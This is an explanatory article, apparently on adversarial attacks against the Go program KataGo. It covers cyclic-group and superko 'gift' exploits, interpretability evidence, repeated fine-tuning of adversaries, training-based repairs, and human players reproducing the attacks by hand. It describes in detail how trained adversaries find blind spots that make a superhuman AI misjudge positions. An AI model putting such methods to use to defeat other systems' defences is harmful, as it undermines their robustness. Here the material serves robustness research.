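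The trained adversary is less flexible than a human player because it relies on predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine's games show that the attack can work without these predictions, since a human who understands the plan can respond to whatever the program plays.

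## What KataGo gets wrong about cyclic groups

KataGo's network rates a ring-shaped group as safe when the opponent can capture it. The lost games are only indirect evidence of this, because the value output covers the whole board and a high estimate could have many causes. Better evidence comes from positions that researchers edited to open or close the ring while leaving the rest of the fight unchanged.

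### Win estimates in lost games

Wang and colleagues recorded the win probability that KataGo and the adversary each predicted at every turn. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. Its estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

To compare many games at once, the researchers calculated the prediction loss

$$\text{loss} = -z\ln p-(1-z)\ln(1-p)$$

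where *p* is the predicted chance of winning and *z* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A prediction of 99% gives a loss of 0.01 if KataGo goes on to win and 4.6 if it goes on to lose. A prediction of 50% gives 0.69 either way.

They averaged this loss for Latest with 4,096 visits, using ordinary self-play games as a baseline. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's loss was well above the baseline for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. Play can continue long after the ring is lost, so this is consistent with KataGo correcting its estimate only when the capture is imminent.

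KataGo is ahead early in the game, so its confident prediction of a win is reasonable until the ring is in danger, even though the loss is high. The error comes later, when KataGo can no longer save the ring and still predicts a win. These estimates include 4,096 visits of search, so the error is not confined to the network's initial evaluation of a position.

In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

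### Opening the ring

The two invented positions below differ by one stone. X is Black, O is White, and the outer white stones belong to safe groups.

```
    Closed ring              Open ring
6   O O O O O O O O      6   O O O O O O O O
5   O X X X X X O O      5   O O X X X X O O
4   O X O . O X . O      4   O X O . O X . O
3   O X O O O X . O      3   O X O O O X . O
2   O X X X X X O O      2   O X X X X X O O
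1   O O O O O O O O      1   O O O O O O O O
    A B C D E F G H          A B C D E F G H
```

On the right, the stone at B5 is white instead of black. Black's stones at B4 and C5 now touch only diagonally, so the group no longer forms a loop. It is still connected, has the same three liberties at D4, G3 and G4, and surrounds White's inside group. In both positions, Black can save the group by playing at D4 to capture the inside stones. A human player would treat the two fights as the same.

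KataGo's developer, David Wu, described testing positions that KataGo misjudged in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an early 2023 LessWrong post explaining the cyclic attack. In many of these positions, KataGo's evaluation became accurate when he broke the ring diagonally, even though the inside group was still surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inside group.

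Wu was replying to the post's author, who suspected that KataGo misjudges any group that encircles a living group. The author doubted that the loop alone could explain the problem, since KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu argued that this is evidence that the loop is the cause, because KataGo handles interior liberties and surrounded groups well in other positions but fails consistently when a large loop is present.

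Wang and colleagues built three pairs of positions on the same principle.

| Origin of the position | Edit that opens the ring | State of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | Marked stones swap colours | Dead |
| Game between one of the researchers and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead |
| Game between the adversary and KataGo, slightly modified | One stone moves by one point | Alive |

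In the first two pairs, many KataGo networks evaluated the closed and open versions very differently, although the edits did not change any group's liberties or status, or the best next moves. The score was the same in the first pair and differed by at most one point in the second. The group was already dead in both versions, so the difference in evaluation was unjustified.

These comparisons are the best evidence that the shape itself matters, because they hold almost everything else fixed. But the researchers chose the positions by hand, and Wu did not publish how many he tried. So the comparisons show that closing a loop can cause a serious misjudgement, but not how often it does.

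Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also misjudged a ring with one stone missing, and they think the network probably still treats the group as a ring. This is compatible with Wu's test because an enemy stone cut the ring there, whereas Black can fill an empty gap at any time. A network that judges groups by their likely connections may therefore treat the ring as already closed.

### Activations at layer 26

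Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network for the source of the error. Each main layer of Latest produces 256 channels. A channel is a 19 by 19 grid of numbers, called activations, one for each point on the board.

The researchers first gave the closed ring from the human game to nine networks without search. These were Latest, four earlier KataGo networks and four later ones. The last two, cp559 and cp580, had trained on ring positions and had become better at judging some of them. At each layer, the researchers compared the other networks with Latest by calculating

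$$D=\frac{\max|a_{\text{other}}-a_{\text{Latest}}|}{\max|a_{\text{Latest}}|}$$

where *a* stands for the activations and each maximum runs over the whole layer. The division is necessary because activations grow larger in later layers.

The networks differed little up to about layer 11. After that, cp580 began to diverge, clearly from about layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. When Wang and colleagues averaged the activations within each channel, both networks with ring training separated from the others after layer 21. They infer that this training had little effect on the early layers, and that KataGo's misjudgement therefore arises later in the network.

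They then plotted every channel separately. At layer 26, two or three channels, most noticeably those labelled M4 and K15, differed between Latest and cp580 across the entire board. Some channels in earlier layers also differed across the entire board, but the overall differences in those layers were small.

The same two channels stood out when the researchers kept Latest fixed and compared closed rings with open ones.

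| Comparison within Latest | Channels M4 and K15 |
|---|---|
| Dead ring from the human game, closed and open | Strong difference |
| Dead ring constructed by hand, closed and open | Strong difference, with the opposite sign |
| Living ring, closed and open | Visible but fainter difference |
| Ring already broken, with an irrelevant stone moved | No unusual difference |

The sign depends on whose turn it is. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is fainter for the living ring because the group is safe whether or not the network misreads the loop. The last comparison is a control showing that these channels do not react to just any small edit.

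Opening the ring therefore changes the same channels as training against the attack, but this correlation doesn't show that the channels cause the mistake. M4 and K15 might only track which player the network predicts will win, since they change over the whole board, including points far from the ring, and their sign follows the player to move. Opening a dead ring changes that prediction greatly, as does training the network to evaluate the ring correctly, while moving an irrelevant stone does not. Channels that only reflected this prediction would show the same pattern.

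The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They say these channels may not be the root cause, because the networks already differ before layer 26, but the channels appear to be the most strongly affected. They recommend studying the channels further and perhaps intervening there.

The missing experiment is to run Latest on a closed ring, replace the activations of M4 and K15 with those from the open version, and check whether the win estimate becomes accurate. If it did, repeating the replacement at earlier layers could show where the error begins. Otherwise, the channels would be a symptom of some other error. The existing study also covers only three pairs and one family of networks, so it can't show whether later variants of the attack involve the same channels.

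One method for such experiments is path patching, which isolates the effect of individual routes through a network. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, from 2023, used it to study how the Go program Leela Zero reads ladders, which are long diagonal chases in which each side has only one sensible move at a time. A researcher who had worked on Leela Zero wrote in the discussion of the cyclic attack that one group had examined a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got far. The researcher expected that a rough explanation of the attack would not be very hard to find.

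More recent work has concentrated on chess. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) replaced or removed internal activations to study how a network represents future positions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measured which parts of a network affect its handling of knight forks, and found that these parts are centred in deeper layers as the playing level rises. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on KataGo's ring error.

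### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu, posting as "polytope", starts his explanation with the network's design. KataGo's network is convolutional, and most of its layers calculate the value at each point from the 3 by 3 block around it. Through these layers, information about one end of a large group can reach the other end only by passing from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. KataGo also has layers that pool information from the whole board, but a general summary does not by itself identify which liberties belong to which group.

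Wu suggests that such a network learns a simple way to count liberties. At each stone, it takes the count of liberties in one direction along the group, adds the stone's own, and passes the total on in the other direction. If the count from the east is three and the stone has a liberty to the north, the network passes a count of four to the west. This gives the correct count in a group without loops, because there is only one path from each liberty to each stone.

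When a group forms a ring, the network's liberty count has no endpoint, so it goes around the group, returns to where it started and adds the same liberties again. To avoid this, the network would have to track where each part of the count came from.

The two positions above can serve as an illustration, although nobody has found these sums inside KataGo. Let *l(s)* be the number of liberties next to stone *s*, and let *s* − 1 be the stone before it in one direction around the group. At each layer, the count arriving at *s* from that direction is

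$$m_{t+1}(s)=m_t(s-1)+l(s-1),\qquad m_0=0$$

The same rule applies in the other direction. A stone's estimate for the group is its own liberties plus the two counts that reach it. In the example, D5, F3 and F4 each have one liberty and the other black stones have none. The estimate at B2 then changes as follows.

| Layers passed | Open ring | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 | 6 |
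| 28 | 3 | 12 |

In the open ring, the estimate reaches the correct value of three and stays there. The closed ring has 14 stones, so every 14 layers the count goes around once more in each direction and adds six liberties. A group that White could capture in three moves then appears to have twelve liberties. Black could safely play elsewhere many times if the group really had twelve, and KataGo does so in the lost games.

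Another comment in the same discussion compares this to a common programming mistake. A program that follows connections from point to point should record which points it has already visited. Without that record, the code is shorter and works on any structure without loops, but fails on loops. The comment proposes that KataGo learned the version without a record, but says this is a guess "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

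Self-play would not usually expose such a shortcut. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only once every few years and tends to make the Go news. The simple procedure would give the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated one. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is right in outline, though perhaps not in detail.

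KataGo does not have to compute liberties itself, because its input includes liberty counts from a separate hand-written algorithm. This seems to count against the literal version. According to Wang and colleagues, the counts were added to fix an older problem, in which Go programs occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was about to be captured.

But Wu has pointed out that strong players judge a race by how many moves the opponent would really need, including any preparatory moves. That number often differs from the number of adjacent empty points. He also thinks the network makes the same mistake with eyes. If it counted one partial eye several times on its way around the ring, it would credit the group with two eyes and rate it as completely safe. An extra liberty has a less definite effect because its value depends on the groups nearby, so Wu recommends that researchers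 study eyes first.

### Predictions about size, depth and architecture

The explanation implies that small rings should cause no trouble. The stones around a one-point eye form a ring, but it is small enough for a few layers to span, and such rings appear in practically every game. KataGo has to judge them correctly to play well.

The simple counting model predicts that, among large rings, the error should be worst for those of moderate size and smaller for very long ones. A count needs 14 layers to travel around a ring of 14 stones and 40 layers to travel around one of 40, but the network has a fixed number of layers. Measuring the error across rings of different lengths with the same number of liberties would test this prediction. The earlier finding that the adversary built rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12 does not test it, because the adversary also needs room for the surrounding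 stones.

A deeper network would not necessarily do better. Extra layers give it more capacity to learn a correct procedure, but they also let a bad procedure repeat its mistake more times as information goes around the ring. The error should also be absent from the earliest layers, before information can travel all the way around. The activation study is consistent with this, since the networks with ring training diverged mainly after layer 16. However, a judgement about a whole group would be expected to form late in the network under almost any explanation.

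The prediction about architecture is the easiest to test. A transformer is a network in which each point can draw information directly from any other, without relaying it through the points between. If the relay were the sole cause, a transformer should judge rings correctly. Wu said in 2023 that this "could go either way" and that he knew of nobody who had tried it. Tseng and colleagues later trained a transformer that also lost to cyclic attacks, so the relay cannot be the whole explanation.

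The other half of Wu's account, the shortage of examples, applies to any network that learns from self-play. He gave it more weight in a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues. Self-play explores ordinary races to capture fairly well, he wrote, but the networks don't apply enough of that knowledge to races involving rings. Those races also differ in many ways that affect the correct move, such as the size of the ring's eye, the state of the inside group and the presence of kos. On this view, the network lacks a general method for rings and has seen too few of them to learn each case separately. This explanation is compatible with double counting but doesn't depend on it.

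### Why search helps only partly

With unlimited search, KataGo would follow every line to the end of the game and never make a mistake. It wins more often against the adversary when given more visits, but this alone does not show that it judges cyclic groups better. More search also makes KataGo harder for the adversary's standard search to predict, and less like most of the opponents the adversary trained against. KataGo might also build fewer cyclic groups when it searches more.

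The ten fixed positions from KataGo's lost games avoid these complications. Wang and colleagues tested them with several amounts of search, along with six more positions that had only three moves between the last chance to win and the capture. The table shows the number of positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move.

| Visits | Ten positions | Six positions, three moves before capture |
|---|---|---|
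| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search clearly helps, but KataGo needs a surprising number of visits for a sequence of only three moves. In the last of the six positions, it failed to find a winning move with one million visits but found one with 2.5 million.

The network also guides the search. If it rates the ring as safe, Black appears free to play elsewhere in every line that stops before the capture. To find the danger, the search has to follow White's moves as they fill the ring's liberties one by one. The policy output likely gives those moves a low probability, since attacking a safe group would waste time.

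A rough calculation shows how quickly the number of playouts needed grows with the length of the line. Suppose each move on the dangerous line receives one tenth of the playouts at its branch. Then, out of *N* playouts, *N*/10^*d* reach the end of a line of *d* moves. With 500,000 playouts, about 500 reach the end of a three-move line, but on average only half a playout reaches the end of a six-move line. For an eight-move line, even ten million playouts would give an average of 0.1. Real searches do better because they give White's attack a larger share of the playouts once it begins to look successful. But the first few discoveries have little effect on an average over thousands of reassuring estimates.

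This is why the adversary benefits from slower traps. In the 25 wins that the Go expert examined against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture always came at least five moves after the last chance to escape. Some traps are beyond any practical search. In five positions, even a billion visits failed to rescue KataGo, a number that Wang and colleagues put at roughly a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

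## KataGo's training on cyclic positions and the attacks that followed

If KataGo misjudges rings because self-play seldom produces them, training it on more rings should help. David Wu began doing this in December 2022, and the original adversary eventually stopped winning. Over the next year and a half, however, researchers fine-tuned that adversary into three new ones, each of which won a large share of its games against a newer official KataGo network by capturing a ring.

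### Practice games that start from a ring

Wu's repair is a form of positional adversarial training. Some practice games start from a position in which the cyclic attack is already under way. KataGo plays both sides from there, and the network learns from the game as it would from any other. KataGo already used this method for other rare positions. Tseng and colleagues report that 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions, including some from the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening.

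Rings received a much smaller share of self-play games. At first, 0.08% of games began from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. As these were added to the training set, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Wu had estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so starting even the initial 0.08% of games from rings would have nearly doubled the number of games containing one. There were still few examples in absolute terms. KataGo gets about 51 rows of training data from each game, and the May 2023 network had trained on about 266 million rows generated since the repair began. Those rows represent about 5.2 million games, of which roughly 4,000 would have started from a ring. By December 2023, the number of games started from a ring had reached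 at least 14,000. By comparison, the original adversary had played about a million games to learn its attack.

The starting position probably matters a great deal. When KataGo plays both sides, the attacking copy also tends to rate the ring as safe, so it is unlikely to attack. If a game starts with the attack nearly complete, an ordinary search can find the capture because it is only a few moves away. The value output then learns that such positions are lost, and in later games the search can use this to detect the danger a few moves earlier.

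The network also learns more per game from hand-picked positions than it would from full games against an adversary. But somebody who understands Go has to choose them, and they cover only the attacks that people have already found.

### The May 2023 network

After five months of this training, KataGo defended much better against the original adversary. The 2022 network had lost every test game when it played without search. The May 2023 network, also without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. The adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after KataGo had trained for several hundred million steps. The December 2023 network never lost to the adversary.

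Wang and colleagues then continued training the original adversary against the repaired network. After 168 million more steps, which took about 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits. It won 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 visits. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for that win rate is wide, from about 7% to 33%.

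The new adversary, may23-adversary, still won by capturing a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. Wu had claimed only limited success in a 2023 Reddit post titled "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now".

### A nearly fixed shape

By December 2023, KataGo had generated 3.3 times as much data under the new training scheme as it had by May. It had also switched to a more efficient 18-block network design.

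Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned may23-adversary against a series of KataGo networks to prepare it to attack the strongest network of that month. The first victim was a network released on 17 August 2023, playing with one visit. They gradually increased the victim's search and periodically replaced it with a newer official network, using 17 networks in all. They called the result continuous-adversary. The last network in its training was released on 11 December, slightly before the one used for the main tests, so continuous-adversary had never played the exact network it beat in those tests.

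The attack won 65% of its games against the December network with 4,096 visits and 27% with 65,536. It had mostly trained against victims with 512 visits or fewer, so it carried over to much deeper search.

The adversary also played much more uniformly than its predecessors. Tseng and colleagues made heat maps of the board at the moment of capture, after rotating and reflecting the games so that the rings lined up. The original adversary's rings varied considerably, while continuous-adversary's covered almost the same points from game to game. Its inside group also nearly always had the same shape, which includes a "double cut", a pattern in which stones of the two colours separate one another.

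*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, follows one of these games move by move. KataGo played with 65,536 visits. By move 65 the adversary had outlined a group in the centre, and by move 98 KataGo had loosely surrounded it. The adversary completed the double cut at move 122. At move 210 KataGo could still have saved its ring, for instance by connecting it to other stones. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the ring at move 217.

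Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had removed many of the ways to attack a ring, leaving the adversary with a narrow one that still worked. This fits the uniform shapes and the lower win rates. But an adversary can also settle on a narrow strategy by chance, because training rewards it for winning, not for finding several ways to win. The next attack suggests that chance played a large part.

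### A second repair and a larger ring

After Tseng and colleagues told Wu about the attack, he added positions from continuous-adversary to KataGo's training in February 2024. He also added positions from the gift attack, which the researchers had discovered at the same time and which does not use a ring. Against the network of May 2024, continuous-adversary won 3% of games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair. KataGo may have learned faster because it already had some practice with rings, or because a single repeated shape is easy to cover with examples.

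Tseng and colleagues then tested whether the May 2024 network was still vulnerable to rings by fine-tuning may23-adversary against it, starting at 16 visits and doubling to at most 1,024. They stopped after 293 GPU-days because games at high visit counts were beginning to take a lot of compute, although the adversary was still improving.

This adversary is called big-adversary because it builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network with 4,096 visits and 56% with 65,536. The table below gives compute in GPU-days. "Further training" is the compute used to fine-tune each adversary from the one before it, and the total includes all its predecessors.

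| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Further training | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (Latest) | Original | 4,096 | 97% | – | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% | – | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | may23-adversary | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 | 3,378 |
| May 2023 | may23-adversary | 100,000 | 17.5% | 1,155 | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | continuous-adversary | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 4,476 |
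| December 2023 | continuous-adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 1,098 | 4,476 |
| December 2023 | big-adversary | 65,536 | 35% | 293 | 3,671 |
| May 2024 | continuous-adversary | 4,096 | 3% | 1,098 | 4,476 |
| May 2024 | big-adversary | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 3,671 |
| May 2024 | big-adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 293 | 3,671 |

The same network with the same amount of search lost 3% of its games to the old adversary and 75% to the new one. Testing against only the old adversary would have made the second repair look almost completely successful.

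None of the three new adversaries matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, so the repairs did make the attack harder. The rising win rates do not show that KataGo became easier to attack, because the adversaries had different curricula and amounts of training, and the researchers stopped each run at a different point.

### Whether the second repair created the opening

The defence against early passing had introduced a new flaw by forcing KataGo to make losing moves in a seki. Training on the narrow shape may likewise have distorted KataGo's judgement of larger rings.

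Playing the new adversary against a network from before the repair tests this. Big-adversary won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network with 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by continuous-adversary, which had trained for months against that network's immediate predecessors. Big-adversary was also effective against older networks of the same design. The seki adversary, by contrast, had lost to KataGo when the defence was switched off.

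The vulnerability therefore existed before February 2024, and the second repair did not create it. The comparison is weaker evidence about the first repair, because all the networks with this design had already trained on some ring positions. But KataGo had trouble with large rings before either repair.

This also weakens the idea that continuous-adversary used a narrow shape because nothing else worked. A larger ring worked at least as well against the same network and took much less fine-tuning to find. Tseng and colleagues guess that the long curriculum slowed continuous-adversary down, and that the adversary found by chance a structure that small changes could not easily improve. They do not think the December network was inherently harder to exploit than its successor.

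Wu gave a similar explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. He wrote that the number of different fights involving rings is enormous, and that an adversary has little pressure to look for a second kind once it has found one that wins. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The inside group may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. Its connections may be solid or loose, and there may be a ko or not. These five features allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, without counting differences in the size of the ring or the number of liberties each group has.

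A person who understands rings can treat most of these combinations alike and capture the inside group in time. By contrast, training on positions based on the original adversary and continuous-adversary protected KataGo's May 2024 network against those two but not against a larger ring.

All three new adversaries descend from the original one, so it's unsurprising that they kept using rings. Their success shows that KataGo was still vulnerable to rings, but not that rings were its only remaining weakness, because fine-tuning a ring-building adversary is a poor way to search for others.

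### The cost of a new attack

Tseng and colleagues measure a program's resistance by the compute an attacker needs. For a victim *v* playing with a fixed amount of search, they define its training-compute robustness at level *p* as

$$R_p(v)=\min\{C(a) : a \text{ wins at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of its games against } v\}$$

where *C(a)* is the cost of training adversary *a*, which may use no more compute per move than the victim. Nobody can try every possible way of training an adversary, so experiments can only give an upper limit. There is always a trivial one at the 50% level, since a second copy of the victim would win half the games. The victim's own training cost is therefore enough.

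For the May 2024 network with 65,536 visits, big-adversary lowers this limit from about 41,500 GPU-days to 3,671, or 9% of the victim's training compute. It wins 56% of its games, just above the required 50%.

It is harder to say how much more compute an attack needed after the repairs. Against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits, the original adversary was already winning most of its games after about 750 GPU-days of training. The adversary that did the same against the May 2024 network took nearly five times as much compute in total, but that total includes 2,223 GPU-days for the original adversary and 1,155 for may23-adversary. A total counted this way grows with each adversary trained from an earlier one, even if the new attack is easy to find. Nobody reported training an adversary from scratch against the May 2024 network, which might have taken less compute or might have failed.

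Someone who already has may23-adversary would need only the 293 GPU-days of further training, less than 1% of the compute used to train the victim. This low figure depends on a good starting point. Wang and colleagues had already found may23-adversary effective against the 18-block networks, even though it had trained against a different design.

### How much extra search helps

The repaired networks lose less often when they search more, but the improvement is small for the amount of extra search. Converted from win rates to Elo, big-adversary's lead over the May 2024 network falls from about 191 points when the network uses 4,096 visits to 42 at 65,536. The network therefore gains about 37 points on that particular adversary each time its search doubles. The December network gained about 70 points per doubling against continuous-adversary.

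KataGo's training site estimates that doubling search speed adds around 150 to 250 points in ordinary games between its networks. Those games use only hundreds of playouts per move, and each doubling normally adds less as the search grows, so part of the difference is expected.

Tseng and colleagues made a fairer comparison by playing each victim against a copy of itself limited to a fixed number of visits. The victim needed more extra search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome its copy. Deeper search still helps, but it corrects this error less efficiently than it overcomes an opponent's ordinary playing strength.

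### Pelrine repeats the attacks by hand

Kellin Pelrine, who had used the original attack without computer help, tried to do the same with the new ones. He studied the adversaries' games and played both attacks against the December 2023 network.

Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win a game with the continuous attack, although KataGo had only 512 visits. He could build the distinctive inside group and get KataGo to surround it, but KataGo kept detecting the danger in time.

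In the successful game, on 19 May 2024, Pelrine played Black. By move 47 he had outlined the inside group. Over the next 60 moves he induced KataGo to give its own group an eye, which had seemed to help in some earlier attacks. KataGo nearly closed the ring at move 232, and Pelrine completed the double cut at move 266.

At move 277 he created a distraction by threatening to cut off a "tail" of stones attached to the ring. The same move filled one of the ring's liberties. If KataGo had saved the tail by connecting it, the whole group would have died. KataGo played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail. KataGo was still well ahead and could have saved the ring by capturing part of the inside group, but it played elsewhere again. Pelrine filled another liberty, and the ring was lost.

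Capturing the tail was valuable in itself, so the move looked natural even apart from the threat to the ring. Pelrine hypothesizes that this made KataGo less likely to examine that threat. KataGo also misplayed the critical move when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits, so the distraction might work against deeper search too.

Continuous-adversary does not seem to use this trick. It may find subtle errors by querying KataGo's network, which Pelrine could not do during a game. The researchers also say its strategy may have a component they failed to identify, so a person could copy the visible shape of the attack without reproducing everything that makes it work.

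The big attack was easier. Pelrine won on his third attempt, on 4 July 2024, against the same network with 4,096 visits. He aimed for a large ring with an eye and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo could not easily save the ring by capturing one of them. The main difficulty was keeping the inside group from growing so big that KataGo might invade it or connect the ring to other stones.

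By move 106 KataGo had outlined the ring. At move 142 it made an eye for the group. This was odd because there were still points to gain elsewhere, and KataGo may have detected some danger. It later threatened to break out but let Pelrine wall it in by move 191. At move 232 it could still have attacked Black's group in the top left and forced a seki between that group and the ring, which would have given it as much time as it needed to capture another of the surrounding groups. Instead, Pelrine gained time to fill one more liberty, and he captured the ring at move 253.

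Three attempts against eight times as much search is a striking difference, but Pelrine won only one game with each attack, and he played the big one after weeks of practice with the continuous one. To compare the attacks, he used both against the December network, so these games do not show that a person can beat the May 2024 network. They do support the conclusion that the December network was vulnerable to the larger ring before KataGo trained against continuous-adversary. They also suggest that the second repair targeted the attack that was harder for people to use.

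### Official networks since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the strongest of its design, but KataGo was already moving to a larger one and released its first 28-block network on 2 May 2024. The project expected this network to be by far the strongest yet for a given number of visits. Tseng and colleagues did not test the 28-block series because they had modified an older version of KataGo to train their adversaries, and supporting the new networks would have taken more engineering work.

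The official networks have changed since then. In March 2026 the project added a 28-block network that an outside contributor had trained with a new optimiser, mostly on KataGo's public data. A larger 40-block network followed in April, and KataGo began using it for self-play. Version 1.17, released on 29 July 2026, was the first to support transformers, which the project described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. In late August the project uploaded the first transformers to the main training run and prepared to use them for self-play. By mid-September its developers thought that training problems were still limiting these networks.

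Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these networks against a cyclic adversary or reported a new attack by Go players. KataGo's public list of updates from May 2024 to September 2026 contains no mention of rings, adversaries or the positions used to train against them. The developers discuss much of their work on Discord, so they may have run informal tests that are hard to find.

Higher ratings can't replace such a test. KataGo rates its networks by playing them against one another, and they are unlikely to set up a losing ring for their opponent. The 2022 network was also far above human strength by this measure. The change to transformers doesn't show that the weakness is gone either, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had it too. The official transformers come from a much longer training run and may judge rings better, but this is a guess.

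An easy first check would be to play the existing adversaries against the new networks. A high win rate would show that the weakness remains, but a low one would mean little, because continuous-adversary won 3% of its games against a network that lost 75% of its games to big-adversary. A stricter test would require training a new adversary against one of the 2026 networks. The last attempt of this kind took 293 GPU-days, although larger victims would require more compute per training game.

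## The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned one adversary from a ring-building predecessor, and it kept building rings against KataGo's December 2023 network. They trained a second adversary against the same network, starting from a checkpoint that had not yet settled on rings, and it found a different exploit. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, which the adversary captures. The superko rule then stops KataGo from capturing one stone in return, and a dead adversary group comes to life.

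### Sending two, receiving one

Go players call this exchange "sending two, receiving one" or "sending two, returning one". The invented position below shows it at the edge of the board. The adversary is Black (X), KataGo is White (O), and the outer white stones belong to safe groups.

```
    Before the gift      White plays C1       Black plays E1
3   O O O O O O      3   O O O O O O      3   O O O O O O
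2   X X X X O O      2   X X X X O O      2   X X X X O O
1   . X . O . O      1   . X O O . O      1   . X . . X O
    A B C D E F          A B C D E F          A B C D E F
```

On the left, Black's group is dead because it has one eye at A1 and cannot make another. If Black tries C1, White answers at A1 and captures all six stones. White can safely play elsewhere, or connect at E1 to remove any doubt.

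Suppose White plays C1 instead. This threatens to capture the whole group by playing A1 next, but it leaves White's stones at C1 and D1 with only one liberty, at E1. Black plays there and captures both. A White reply at D1 would capture the stone at E1 and leave Black with one eye again, but superko forbids it because it would recreate the left-hand board exactly. White has to play elsewhere, and Black plays D1. The group is now alive with eyes at A1 and C1, so nine points that belonged to White belong to Black.

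The gift would be pointless even without superko. If White could recapture, the board would look as it did before, but with Black to move, so White would have achieved no more than by passing. A human player would not offer the stones. Tseng and colleagues suggest connecting at the point where the adversary is about to capture, which is E1 here.

Whether White can recapture depends on which ko rule applies. The ordinary ko rule forbids only a return to the position just before the opponent's last move, so it would allow the recapture. Positional superko, which applied in these games, forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones, so it rules the recapture out. Situational superko forbids such a move only if the same player would be next to move as before. It would allow the recapture, because White was to move on the left-hand board and Black would be to move afterward.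 According to KataGo's rules page, Chinese tournaments normally use the ordinary ko rule, although one online server applies positional superko under the name "Chinese rules".

Go programs had met this problem before. *Superko in KGS Computer Go Tournaments* lists a game from September 2005 in which the program Viking5 resigned an otherwise won position because superko ruled out its preferred move after the same kind of exchange. The pattern also came up in *KataGo planned rules*, where David Wu, posting as lightvector, discussed a draft of KataGo's rules. The draft had a clause to end games that might otherwise repeat this cycle forever, since a player loses no points by repeating it under area scoring.

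### A game with two costly gifts

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo played White with 512 visits. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary later placed stones inside KataGo's territory, notably at moves 117 and 127. KataGo could eventually have captured these stones with correct play.

At move 206 KataGo first offered two stones at the top. This did no damage, and KataGo repeated it several times, there and on the left. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top, so another gift there would provide the second eye it needed. KataGo made that gift at move 344. The adversary captured the two stones, superko barred the recapture, and the adversary's group was alive by move 347. KataGo still appeared to be winning, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

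Reviving a group usually gains fewer points than capturing a large ring. In nine sample wins on the same page, the gift adversary's median margin was 38.5 points. In eight sample wins by the two ring-building adversaries trained against the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, the smallest margin was 115.5 points. The gift adversary therefore has to keep the game fairly close until KataGo makes its mistake.

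### Why KataGo offers the stones

A reader of *Beyond the Board* wondered whether the attack delays the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Wu replied that it does not. In his view, the policy and value outputs both fail over a sequence of two or three moves.

He changed the superko rule, which KataGo receives as part of its input, and examined the network's outputs in these positions. The predictions stayed the same, although the rule decides whether the adversary's group lives. In a similar comparison, researchers opened a ring by changing a single stone, and the network made the opposite error, changing its estimate when it should have stayed the same.

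The miniature helps to explain how a network could learn this mistake. Suppose White's first stone is at C1 instead of D1, and both D1 and E1 are empty. White has to play D1, because Black would otherwise play there, capture the stone at C1 and live. Black then captures both white stones by playing E1, and White recaptures one stone by playing D1. This time the recapture is legal, because the board has never before had a lone white stone at D1, so Black's group is dead.

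In both cases, White's second stone produces the middle board in the diagram. Whether White has killed or revived the group depends only on which stone came first. Wu says such shapes arise fairly often in real games with a move order that makes them harmless, and that the type of superko hardly ever affects the result. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from the harmless cases.

Tseng and colleagues find the gift strange because KataGo had trained with superko and has an input that marks the moves it forbids. But that input probably doesn't mark the recapture when KataGo is choosing whether to play the gift, because the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the two stones. Search could reach that position, but KataGo's evaluation of it would also have to reflect that the adversary's group can now live.

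### Training and the stalling problem

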